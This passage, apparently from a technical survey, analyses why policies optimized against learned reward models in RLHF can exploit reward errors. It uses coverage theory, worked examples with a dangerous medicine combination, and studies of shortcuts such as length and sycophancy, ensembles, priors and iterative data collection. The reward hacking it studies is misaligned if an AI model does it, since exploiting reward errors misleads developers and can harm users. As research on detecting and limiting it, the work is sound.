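$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,y_i')\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,y_i')\big)^\top,$$

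which records how much the two responses in each pair differ, in every direction of feature space. A policy is well covered if the data vary enough in the direction that separates its average features from those of a typical response. A feature that all responses share cancels out, so the data don't need to reveal its weight.

Even with a correct linear reward, the learner needs caution. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner has. A pessimistic version of the same fit has a regret that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. They also prove that if $\Lambda$ is the feature-based coefficient of the best policy, every algorithm has a regret of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem, once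 $n$ is large enough. Linear structure therefore replaces coverage of responses with coverage of features, and feature coverage can be much better but is not guaranteed to be good.

### An example with two features

Suppose people ask which medicine to take for a common complaint, and an answer's reward depends only on which of two medicines it recommends. The reference policy recommends only the first medicine or only the second, each with probability 0.4995, and both with probability 0.001. A policy that always recommends both has a coverage coefficient of 1,000.

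If the rewards could be unrelated, the squared error on the answer with both medicines could be $1{,}000\,\varepsilon^2$, as in the two-world example. But suppose that the benefits of the medicines add up, so that the reward is $\theta_1$ for the first, $\theta_2$ for the second and $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ for both. If the reward model's errors about the two weights are $u$ and $v$, then

$$\varepsilon^2 = 0.4995\,(u^2 + v^2) + 0.001\,(u+v)^2 \;\ge\; 0.25\,(u+v)^2,$$

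because $(u+v)^2$ is at most $2(u^2+v^2)$. The squared error on the answer with both medicines is therefore at most about $4\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, a pessimistic learner would have to reduce that answer's predicted reward by 0.02 instead of 0.32.

This calculation starts from a bound on the error in the rewards themselves and assumes that recommending neither medicine is worth exactly zero. Comparisons don't supply that information. Nearly all of them compare the two single medicines, so they give information about $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ but not $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. A reward model could overrate both medicines by the same amount and still predict nearly every choice correctly. As measured by $\Sigma$, the data vary about 1,000 times more in the direction that compares the medicines than in the direction that combines them.

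Answers that recommend neither medicine could supply the missing information. The next table gives the coefficient $C_{\mathcal R}(\pi)^2$ for the policy that always recommends both medicines, assuming the learner has only comparisons.

| Share of answers with neither medicine | Share with each medicine alone | Share with both | If benefits add up | If the medicines may interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
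| 0 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 4.0 | 499.5 |

Assuming that the benefits add up doesn't lower the coefficient with the data in the first row. With the data in the second row, the same assumption lowers it by a factor of more than 100, even though answers with both medicines are just as rare. The extra comparisons could also come from other prompts, as long as the medicines have the same weights there.

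*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* uses a related measure, which compares how widely two policies spread their responses in feature space. Its coefficient is the smallest number $C$ for which the target policy's variance in every direction is at most $C$ times that of the policy that supplies the data. With the data in the second row, a policy that gives all four kinds of answer equally often has a coefficient of about 2.2 but a largest probability ratio of 250. The measure suits policies that vary their answers, but it is zero for a policy that always gives the same response, so it would not reveal the danger of always recommending both medicines.

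### When the assumed structure is wrong

Suppose each medicine has a reward of 0.5 on its own, but the two are dangerous together, so recommending both has a reward of 0, the same as recommending neither. If the reward model scores an answer by adding the benefits of its medicines, it learns the correct rewards for the common answers but predicts a reward of about 1 for the answer with both. Its mean squared error is only about 0.001. A policy optimized against this model recommends both medicines every time, and its true reward falls from 0.333 to 0.

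A pessimistic learner that makes the same assumption would not avoid the decline. With a coefficient of 4.0 and this average error, it would bound the error in the predicted advantage of recommending both at 0.09, but the actual error is about 1. The guarantees of Zhan and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues don't apply, because the reward class no longer contains the true reward.

The learner could add an interaction term, a third weight that counts only when an answer recommends both medicines. The class would then contain the true reward, but the coefficient would go back up to 499.5, because only answers that recommend both medicines carry information about the new weight, and 1,000 sampled responses would include about one of them. The learner therefore has to choose between a small class that may be wrong and a large class that needs far more data, and its existing data give it little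 help in choosing.

This choice is harder to see in a neural network because training usually changes the features along with the final weights. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed only to simplify their analysis. A network can represent interactions between features, but whether it learns a particular one depends on the data and the training procedure. It can represent many more functions than it is likely to learn, so neither the ordinary coverage coefficient nor a linear one describes its generalization exactly.

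### Problems with many steps

In tasks with a sequence of decisions, even a correct linear structure with good feature coverage may not be enough. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the expected future reward of every policy is linear in $d$ known features, and that the data vary equally in all feature directions, which is the best coverage possible. Estimating the value of a given policy over $H$ steps can still require on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples. With 20 features and 10 steps, this is about ten billion, ignoring constants.

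The difficulty arises because the learner can't value a decision at the first step without estimating what will follow, which depends on estimates for later steps, and each step can multiply the error. Wang and colleagues extend the result to choosing a policy by adding an initial choice between a fixed reward and the hard problem. To choose well, the learner has to know the hard problem's value.

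In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove a lower bound that holds even when the data cover every situation a policy can reach and the learner knows that the correct value function is one of only two candidates. The number of samples needed grows at least like the cube root of the number of situations. In their construction, the data also include situations that no policy can reach, and the learner cannot easily tell these from the reachable ones. A second theorem covers data drawn from situations that policies do reach. The number of samples needed is then either nearly as large or exponential in the coverage coefficient or the effective number of steps.

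These results don't apply to the usual one-step treatment of preference learning, where the reward model scores a complete response and the learner doesn't have to build one estimate on another. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary least squares succeeds under their assumptions when there is only one step, and Zhu and colleagues give the corresponding guarantee for learning from comparisons. Foster and colleagues' construction also needs at least three steps and random transitions. Writing a response token by token has no random transitions, because each token is just added to the text. The bounds could still matter for an agent that learns offline to hold long conversations or use tools, because other people or programs affect what happens next.

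Assumptions about how the data were collected can also make a large difference in these longer tasks. In Che's survey of linear methods, linear values and coverage for every policy are enough when the data are complete sequences generated by a policy, but not when they are separate transitions.

A further problem is that annotators judge whole sequences, and Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage at each step then doesn't guarantee a small regret, even with unlimited comparisons and a reward that is a sum over steps. Coverage ratios can be much larger for whole sequences than for single steps. If a policy makes each of 100 choices with 1.1 times its probability in the data, the ratio for the whole sequence is about 14,000.

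For example, if we treat each medicine as a separate decision, the data in the first row of the table include each recommendation about half the time but provide almost no information about the two together. For a language model, covering every step is also no easier than covering the whole response, because the context of the last token is all of the preceding text.

### What reward models learn from familiar responses

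Whether generalization prevents overoptimization in practice depends on the patterns that reward models learn. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) study shortcuts, which are features that correlate with preferred answers in the training data but aren't what people want. For example, if annotators often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. It would then generalize to unfamiliar answers by favoring longer ones, even when they contain no more information.

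Their results on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answers with subtle differences in content and style, suggest that such errors are common. All 13 reward models compared picked the better of two answers at least 80% of the time at the easy level, but ten of them were right less than half the time at the hard level. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so some property of the worse answers must have raised their scores.

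Ye and colleagues developed a training method called PRISM to reduce the use of shortcuts. It measures some features directly, such as an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and uses GPT-4o to rate others, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). PRISM adjusts the usual Bradley–Terry loss according to how similar the two answers are in these features. It also penalizes any correlation between the features and the predicted rewards.

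The next table compares PRISM with a standard reward model on RewardBench, another benchmark of answer pairs. Both use Llama-3 8B as the base model, and the figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Category | Bradley–Terry | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Difficult chat | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 91.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 93.1 |
| Average | 84.7 | 87.8 |

PRISM clearly improved on the standard model, but the best earlier method with the same base model already averaged 87.0. On the hard level of RM-Bench, PRISM was right 46.9% of the time, almost the same as a leading model of the same size (46.6%) and below the best result in the comparison (53.0%). PRISM therefore made reward models somewhat more reliable but did not solve the cases where misleading cues are strongest.

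Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, while the standard model's scores correlated strongly with length. Policies trained with PRISM also had higher win rates against GPT-4 than policies trained with three other reward models. However, the best-of-N test used only eight samples, which is weak optimization compared with the thousands of samples at which earlier experiments found large declines. PRISM also works only on features that its developers think to include, and one of these was helpfulness, which a reward model should usually reward.

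These benchmarks measure how reward models rank preselected answers. Optimization pushes a policy toward answers with high scores, which may contain types of error that a benchmark doesn't. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to keep only the information that helps predict preferences, then compared the internal features of answers from before and after optimization. Across four language models and 15 data sets, answers that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers, far from the answers the language model gave before optimization.

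They measure this distance in a way that closely resembles feature coverage. If $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the features of ordinary answers, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an answer with features $\phi$ is

$$(\phi - \mu)^\top S^{-1}(\phi - \mu).$$

A difference therefore counts for more in directions where ordinary answers vary little. Miao and colleagues penalize this distance during training and prove that the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism in the reward model's feature space. A policy can then give an answer whose exact wording is rare, as long as the answer's features are familiar. They also use the distance to detect exploitation, flagging an answer if a distance at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time under normally distributed features.

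Their finding is good evidence that the failures they studied occur where feature coverage is poor, and that developers can use this to limit them. But the test depends on having the right features. In the medicine example, the answer that recommends both medicines has a squared distance of 999 with the first set of data, and the test flags it. With the second set, the squared distance is 7.9, below the threshold of 9.2 for two features. If the medicines are dangerous together, the test would miss the harmful answer, because the data cover each of its two features and the model has no feature for their combination.

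### Errors that every reward model shares

Another way to detect unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. A cautious developer can then use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement. Miao and colleagues credit two groups, led by Thomas Coste and Jacob Eisenstein, with showing in 2023 that such ensembles reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein's group also found that ensembles don't eliminate it, because all the members can make similar errors. Later work averages the models' weights instead of their scores, which gives a single reward model.

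To see why, suppose that each of $M$ reward models has an error on some answer with two parts. One part, $s$, is the same for all of them, and the other varies independently between models with variance $v$. The expected squared error of their average score is

$$s^2 + \frac{v}{M}.$$

Adding more models reduces the second term but not the first. Disagreement between the models provides an estimate of $v$ but no information about $s$, so the developer may see nearly identical scores for an answer that every model scores far too highly.

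An ensemble works best when the data don't determine the reward and the models' predictions differ. The first set of medicine data barely constrains the combined weight of the two medicines, so models with different random initializations could estimate it very differently. With the second set, any model that assumes additive benefits will predict a reward of about 1 for recommending both. If the medicines are dangerous together, every model in the ensemble will make the same wrong prediction.

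Shortcuts in the training data produce shared errors in the same way. If longer answers win most comparisons, training on those comparisons pushes every model toward rewarding length. The RM-Bench results suggest that separately developed reward models can have similar weaknesses, since most of them did worse than chance at the hard level. Combining such models can lower accuracy further. If five models were each right 45% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right only about 41% of the time.

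Miao and colleagues argue that ensembles don't directly address the problem that reward models tend to learn features unrelated to what people want. Using more varied models in the ensemble could help with some shared errors. In the medicine example, a model with an interaction term might score answers that recommend both medicines differently from the other models, because the data hardly constrain that term. The difference would show the developer that the score is unreliable, but the developer would still need judgements of such answers to find out whether the combination is safe.

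## The reply that prior knowledge replaces the worst case with an average case

A developer with no judgements of answers that recommend both medicines may still know that most such combinations are safe, or that most are dangerous. Minimax lower bounds do not account for this knowledge, because they measure an algorithm by its result on the worst reward function in a class, however implausible. The alternative is to give every reward function a prior probability and measure the algorithm by its average result. If the prior is right, optimizing a suitable learned reward never lowers the expected true reward, even where coverage is poor.

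### Averaging over two worlds

In the two-world example, a common response has a reward of 0.5, and a rare one has a reward 0.316 higher in one world and 0.316 lower in the other. No learner can keep its regret below 0.158 in both worlds.

Suppose the learner also knows that the good world has probability 90%. The rare response's average reward is then $0.9 \times 0.816 + 0.1 \times 0.184 = 0.753$, so the learner should always give it. The expected regret is $0.1 \times 0.316 = 0.032$, a fifth of the worst-case minimum. This policy still loses 0.316 compared with the common response in the bad world, but the average-case guarantee gives that loss little weight because the bad world is unlikely.

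If the two worlds are equally likely, the rare response has an average reward of 0.5, and every policy has an expected regret of 0.158. This equals the minimax bound, so a prior helps only if it favours one world.

Statisticians choose between average-case and worst-case guarantees in other problems too. According to *The E-Posterior* (2023), Bayesian assessments are valid for any decision problem if the prior truly represents one's beliefs. The paper develops an alternative with guarantees that hold for every possible parameter value.

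### Why a correct posterior mean prevents decline

Let $T$ be the preference data, and suppose the reward model gives each response its posterior mean, which is the average of its true reward over the prior after taking the data into account:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[r^*(x,y) \mid T].$$

Now choose any policy $\pi_T$ using only these data. Once $T$ is known, the policy's probabilities are fixed, so

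$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi_T) \mid T] = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_T(y \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}[r^*(x,y) \mid T] = \hat J(\pi_T).$$

The expected true reward equals the predicted reward for every policy that depends on the true reward only through the data, including one that optimizes $\hat r$ without any penalty. Aouad and colleagues use this identity in one of their proofs. Weakening a penalty never lowers the predicted reward, so it never lowers the expected true reward either. Both stop rising once the policy always gives the response with the highest posterior mean.

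The identity has no coverage term, because even a response absent from the data has a posterior mean. Poor coverage can leave that mean uninformative, as when the two worlds are equally likely. Regret then stays high, but on average the policy does not get worse.

A numerical example shows how this differs from trusting raw estimates. Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner knows the rewards of ten common responses exactly. It also has one noisy estimate for each of 1,000 rare responses, with errors that have a standard deviation of 3. The best common response has a true reward of 1.54 on average. The highest estimate among the rare responses averages about 10.3, but the response with that estimate has an average true reward of only 1.03. A learner that picks the highest estimate nearly always picks a rare response, and on average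 does worse than if it ignored them.

True rewards account for only a tenth of the variance in the estimates for rare responses, so the posterior mean divides each of these estimates by ten. The learner then picks a rare response only if its reduced estimate is still higher than that of the best common response, and the learner's average reward rises to about 1.6.

In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described this kind of disappointment in decision analysis, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than its estimate. They proposed Bayesian adjustment as a form of "disciplined skepticism". But an accurate estimate for the chosen option doesn't guarantee that it was the best choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats estimating the chosen option's value and choosing the best option as separate goals in the analysis of experiments, and shows that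 the best correction depends on which goal the decision-maker has.

### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose the learner in the two-world example assigns the good world a probability of 90%, but the correct figure is 10%. Optimization raises the predicted reward from 0.5 to 0.753, while the expected true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.247. The data cannot correct the mistake, because they contain no information about the rare response.

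Wrong assumptions about noise have a similar effect. If the learner with 1,000 rare responses assumes its errors have a standard deviation of 1, it divides the estimates by two instead of ten. It again picks a rare response nearly every time, with a predicted reward of about 5.1 and an actual reward of 1.03.

A reward model trained in the usual way at best approximates a posterior mean, because training selects one function that fits the comparisons well and does not average over others that fit nearly as well. In the three-response example, the predicted reward of 1.1 for the bad response C cannot be a posterior mean under any prior that limits rewards to between 0 and 1. The declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured are also hard to reconcile with correct posterior means. The guarantee holds only on average, so a single decline could be bad luck, but they found the same pattern with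 reward models of many sizes.

### How much reward a data set can support

Aouad and colleagues use an average-case model to calculate how much optimization can gain from a given amount of data. The true rewards $R_i$ of the $n$ possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability $p$, independently of the others. When $p$ is larger, different prompts share more admissible responses, so judgements made for one prompt are more useful for another.

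The data consist of $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt that will come later. The base policy is "reward-blind", meaning that its choice of response is independent of the rewards, and its average reward is therefore $\mu$. If a trained policy has an expected KL divergence of at most $K$ from the base policy, its expected gain over $\mu$ satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

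The proof derives one limit from $K$ and another from $M$. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$, a standard inequality says that $\mathbb{E}_P f \le \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q e^f$. Let $P$ describe the trained policy and $Q$ the base policy, and let $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Rewards under the base policy follow the bell curve, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. This gives

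$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the limit from the data, note that $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different responses. Every other response still has a posterior mean of $\mu$, so choosing it adds nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most the average of $Z$, the largest amount by which any judged, admissible response exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. There are on average at most $2pM$ such responses, and adding up their contributions gives

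$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

These limits hold however the developer fits the reward model, with or without noise in the comparisons. To show that the limits are nearly tight, Aouad and colleagues choose $m = \lfloor\sqrt{2M}\rfloor$ responses and compare every pair, which takes at most $M$ comparisons. Noiseless comparisons reveal the complete ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of up to $e^K$ of the ranked responses that the prompt admits and gives the best one. Choosing the best of $s$ responses instead of a random one adds at most $\log s$ to the KL divergence, so the policy stays within its budget. When comparisons are noisy, Aouad and colleagues rank responses by the share of comparisons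 won, and for a fixed noise level the resulting loss disappears as $m$ grows.

The next table gives the limit from the data for $\sigma = p = 1$, and the gain of this construction when $K$ is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Upper limit on the gain | Responses ranked | Gain of the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 34 | 2.1 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 774 | 3.2 |

Five hundred times as much data raises the upper limit by only 37%. For very large $M$ and $K$, the upper limit and the construction's gain differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt 2$.

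The theorems limit how high the true reward can rise, but they don't imply that it will then fall. Aouad and colleagues use the posterior mean as the reward model in their construction, so a larger $K$ can't lower the expected true reward. They recommend letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$ and warn that faster growth risks overoptimization. In their model, that risk exists only when the reward model is not the correct posterior mean.

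### Experiments with an artificial judge

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labeled pairs. They then optimized against each model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. They used two methods, best-of-N and a reweighting of the responses that approximates the KL-penalized solution.

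For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any optimization strength, then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to these peaks. The next table shows how much of the variation each curve explains for the smallest reward model with best-of-N.

| $f(M)$ | $R^2$, noiseless labels | $R^2$, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
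| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The experiments clearly rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but for this reward model they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. When the labels are noisy, $\log M$ fits slightly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because a straight line in $\log M$ between the endpoints of the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve differs from it by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the larger reward models with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better.

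The results support the shape of the curve more than the model behind it. The fits leave $a$ and $b$ free, so they do not test the predicted limits. With N = 8,192, best-of-N has a KL divergence of about 8.0, so the formula limits the gain to $4.0\sigma$. If $p$ were 1, this limit would be tighter than the one from the data for any $M$ above about 1,500, yet the peaks kept following the same curve up to 300,000 comparisons.

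The test prompts were also not in the training data, so the gains must come from what the reward models learned about similar responses. The theory treats rewards as independent and represents all generalization between prompts with a single number, $p$. The gold rewards also weren't exactly normal. Their distributions had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts whose scores Aouad and colleagues examined.

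The experiments used the gold reward to locate each peak. A developer who has only the learned reward would not know when to stop optimizing and could end up well past the peak. The experiments therefore measure how much improvement is available when optimization stops near the peak, and do not show that ordinary reward models level off. The plots of predicted and gold reward cannot test the posterior-mean identity either, because each quantity is divided by its own standard deviation.

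### Pretraining and the starting policy

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, which could make good responses more common in the reference policy. That would improve coverage, and better coverage lowers the unavoidable worst-case regret.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain how pretraining can produce such coverage. For a policy $\pi$ that does well at some task, they measure the probability that a response from $\pi$ is at least $N$ times likelier under $\pi$ than under the pretrained model:

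$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

If answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N with roughly $N$ samples falls short of $\pi$ by about $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. This result assumes that best-of-N selects with the task's true reward, so errors in a learned reward would add to the shortfall.

Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction tends to give the model good coverage of its training distribution, and that this coverage can improve faster than the average prediction loss. They assume that the training distribution contains good answers to the task. If 10% of its answers are correct, for example, a model that covers it well will also answer correctly reasonably often. The theorems don't guarantee this when the training distribution almost never gives a correct answer.

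In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, coverage predicted best-of-N's success at large N better than KL divergence from the data did. Coverage also sometimes got worse during training while KL divergence kept improving. Developers generally can't calculate the coverage of real pretraining data, because they don't know the probability of each response in those data. Repeated sampling provides more direct evidence. Huang, Block and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 in which standard language models had good coverage of desirable responses on standard tasks.

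Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, call coverage a form of "hidden knowledge" in the base model. They study a learner that can request rewards for new responses, with policies based on a weighted sum of known features. Such a learner can use reward data efficiently without good coverage. But in the worst case the number of responses it must sample from the model is at least on the order of

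$$\min\left\{\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\ e^{R/\beta}\right\},$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best policy for the true reward with a KL penalty and $R$ is the reward range. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a base model with a largest ratio of 1,000 lowers this requirement from about 485 million samples to about 1,000. Foster and colleagues show that good coverage allows efficient learning in their setting, but they do not measure how good the coverage of existing language models is.

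### A good starting policy can also mislead

A pretrained policy that favours good responses is not reward-blind, so it violates an assumption of the Gaussian model. But optimization can discard the information in that policy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows the consequences of its actions and optimizes a fixed reward for outcomes. They call a reward model coherent if its prediction is the average true reward given the reward model itself. Even with a coherent reward model, their agent can do worse than a policy chosen without any information.

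For example, suppose only 1% of possible outcomes are safe, but ordinary behaviour leads to a safe outcome 95% of the time. A reward model with almost no information gives every outcome a score of about 0.01. That score is correct for an outcome picked at random, but far too low for the outcomes of ordinary behaviour. An agent that optimizes small differences in these scores may abandon ordinary behaviour for an outcome that is almost certainly unsafe.

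In this example, the optimized policy's predicted reward and expected true reward are both close to 0.01, so the posterior-mean identity still holds for that policy. Expected reward falls because the reward model scores the starting policy too low. A posterior mean that also accounted for which outcomes ordinary behaviour produces would score those outcomes at 0.95, and optimizing it would not lower the expected reward.

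Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information a reward model needs to avoid this failure. Suppose, in a simple version of their setup, that each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million and that we want the optimized policy to be safe 90% of the time. The reward model must then contain at least 5.5 million bits of information about the true reward. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so this requires at least 5.5 million comparisons.

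The calculation treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent. If outcomes fall into known clusters with equal rewards and some cluster is attainable in one environment in a thousand, the requirement can fall to about 5,500 bits. Marklund and colleagues doubt that clustering would help this much, because they expect similar outcomes to be attainable in the same environments. They also prove that, under mild conditions, optimizing a reward model with very little information can still improve on the starting policy if a KL penalty limits the optimization.

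### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it already represents many concepts before it is trained on any comparisons. The pretrained model acts somewhat like a prior because it influences the scores of responses that the comparisons barely cover. For example, a model that has learned about drug interactions from medical texts might recognize a dangerous combination that no annotator has judged. But this knowledge helps only if it affects the reward, and the model may inherit a bias instead.

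Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this influence in ten leading reward models based on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. The reward models scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those based on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those based on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The word probabilities of the pretrained language models showed the same difference.

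They then trained reward models from both families on identical comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and in a test with a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even then. Another group's reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method may have preserved more of the original language model.

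These experiments show that pretraining has a lasting effect on reward models, but not that it supplies a correct prior. The same prior and data determine a single posterior mean for each response, apart from the overall level of the rewards. Two reward models that rank the same answers differently after identical training therefore can't both give the correct posterior means. The experiments also cover only short answers and a few kinds of values, so they don't show how accurately either model would score the unusual responses that strong optimization can produce.

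## The reply that new preference data can be collected during training

A developer can collect judgements of responses that nobody has judged yet, for which neither a prior nor pretraining guarantees accurate scores. After optimizing a policy, the developer samples pairs of its responses, asks annotators to compare them, retrains the reward model and optimizes the policy again. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems whose developers used this iterative approach.

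The minimax lower bounds don't cover this procedure, because they assume a fixed dataset. In the two-world example, the learner receives the same information whether the rare response is 0.316 better than the common one (the good world) or 0.316 worse (the bad world). Suppose the learner gives each response half the time and collects 200 comparisons. About 100 of them pair the rare response with the common one, and the rare response wins about 58 of these in the good world and 42 in the bad world. A learner that picks the response with more wins is wrong about 6% of the time, which lowers its expected regret from 0.158 to about 0.018. If the pairs came from the reference policy, 200 comparisons would probably not contain the rare response.

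Researchers use the word "online" for two different procedures. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for RLHF that collects further preference data during training. Song and colleagues use it for methods such as PPO, which sample responses from the current policy but score them with a fixed reward model. Sampling without new judgements provides no new information about the true reward, so the lower bounds still apply to these methods.

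### Correcting the score of response C

In the three-response example, optimizing with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ produces a policy that gives the good response B 57% of the time and the overrated bad response C 42% of the time, although C made up only 0.1% of the original data.

If the developer collects 500 comparisons from this policy, about 243 of them pair B with C. The reward model predicts that B will win 115 of these, but B wins about 178. Chance would typically change that number by about 7, so the new data clearly contradict the old score. After retraining, the estimated gap between B and C is close to its true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.15.

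The next table assumes that the developer keeps the original data, the reward model stays accurate on A and B, and each round of optimization restarts from the reference policy.

| Round | Share of C in the newest data | Predicted reward for C | Probability of B | Probability of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 42% | About 0 | 0.996 | Below $10^{-7}$ | 0.998 |

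The first round also improved coverage of the best policy, which always answers B. That policy's coverage coefficient is 100 relative to the reference policy and 1.7 relative to the first optimized policy.

This correction can fail if optimization goes too far before the new judgements arrive. Without a penalty, the policy produces only C, so every new pair compares C with itself and the annotators' choices contain no information. Drawing the second response in each pair from the reference policy avoids this. Nearly all pairs then compare C with the ordinary response A, and A wins 62% of the time, whereas the reward model predicts 35%.

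On-policy data are also much better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low, because optimization makes overrated responses common enough to judge and underrated ones even rarer. Suppose the reward model scored C correctly but gave B only 0.4, below A's 0.5. Optimization with $\beta = 0.05$ would reduce B's share of responses from 1% to about 0.14%, so 1,000 new responses would contain only one or two examples of B.

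### How coverage improves from round to round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that repeated rounds can improve coverage very quickly. In the version of DPO it analyses, each round draws $n$ pairs from the current policy, gets a judgement for each pair and fits the next policy to the new batch. The penalty always measures distance from the original base policy $\pi_0$. All policies have the form

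$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ gives known features of a response. The target is the best policy for the true reward with the KL penalty.

Let $r_k$ be the distance between the parameters of the policy in round $k$ and those of the target, and let $R$ be the largest possible starting distance. Let $C(r)$ be the largest feature-based coverage coefficient that the target can have relative to any policy within distance $r$ of it. $C(r)$ equals 1 when $r = 0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$.

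By Proposition 3.1, the distance after one more round is, with high probability, at most

$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}},$$

where $A$ combines the number of features, the range of rewards and some smaller factors. Better coverage therefore makes the same number of comparisons more informative.

To see why the improvement continues, assume, as the paper does in its simplest case, that $\sqrt{C(r)}$ is a convex function. Its graph then lies below the straight line from 1 at $r = 0$ to $\sqrt{C(R)}$ at $r = R$, which gives

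$$r_{k+1} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{A}{n}}\left(1 + \frac{r_k}{R}\sqrt{C(R)}\right).$$

Now choose a batch size of at least $A\,C(R)/(\eta^2R^2)$ for some $\eta$ below 1. The bound becomes

$$r_{k+1} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{A}{n}} + \eta\, r_k.$$

Each round multiplies the distance by at most $\eta$ and adds a small amount that does not depend on coverage. The distance therefore shrinks exponentially until it is comparable to $\sqrt{A/n}$, which is about what a learner could achieve if all its data had come from the target policy.

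For example, suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the initial coefficient is 1,000 and $A = 1$. With 1,000 comparisons per round, the policy approaches the target as follows.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 1.2 | 0.034 |

If all 3,000 comparisons came from the base policy, the same formula would give a distance of 0.58. Reaching 0.034 would take about 840,000 such comparisons.

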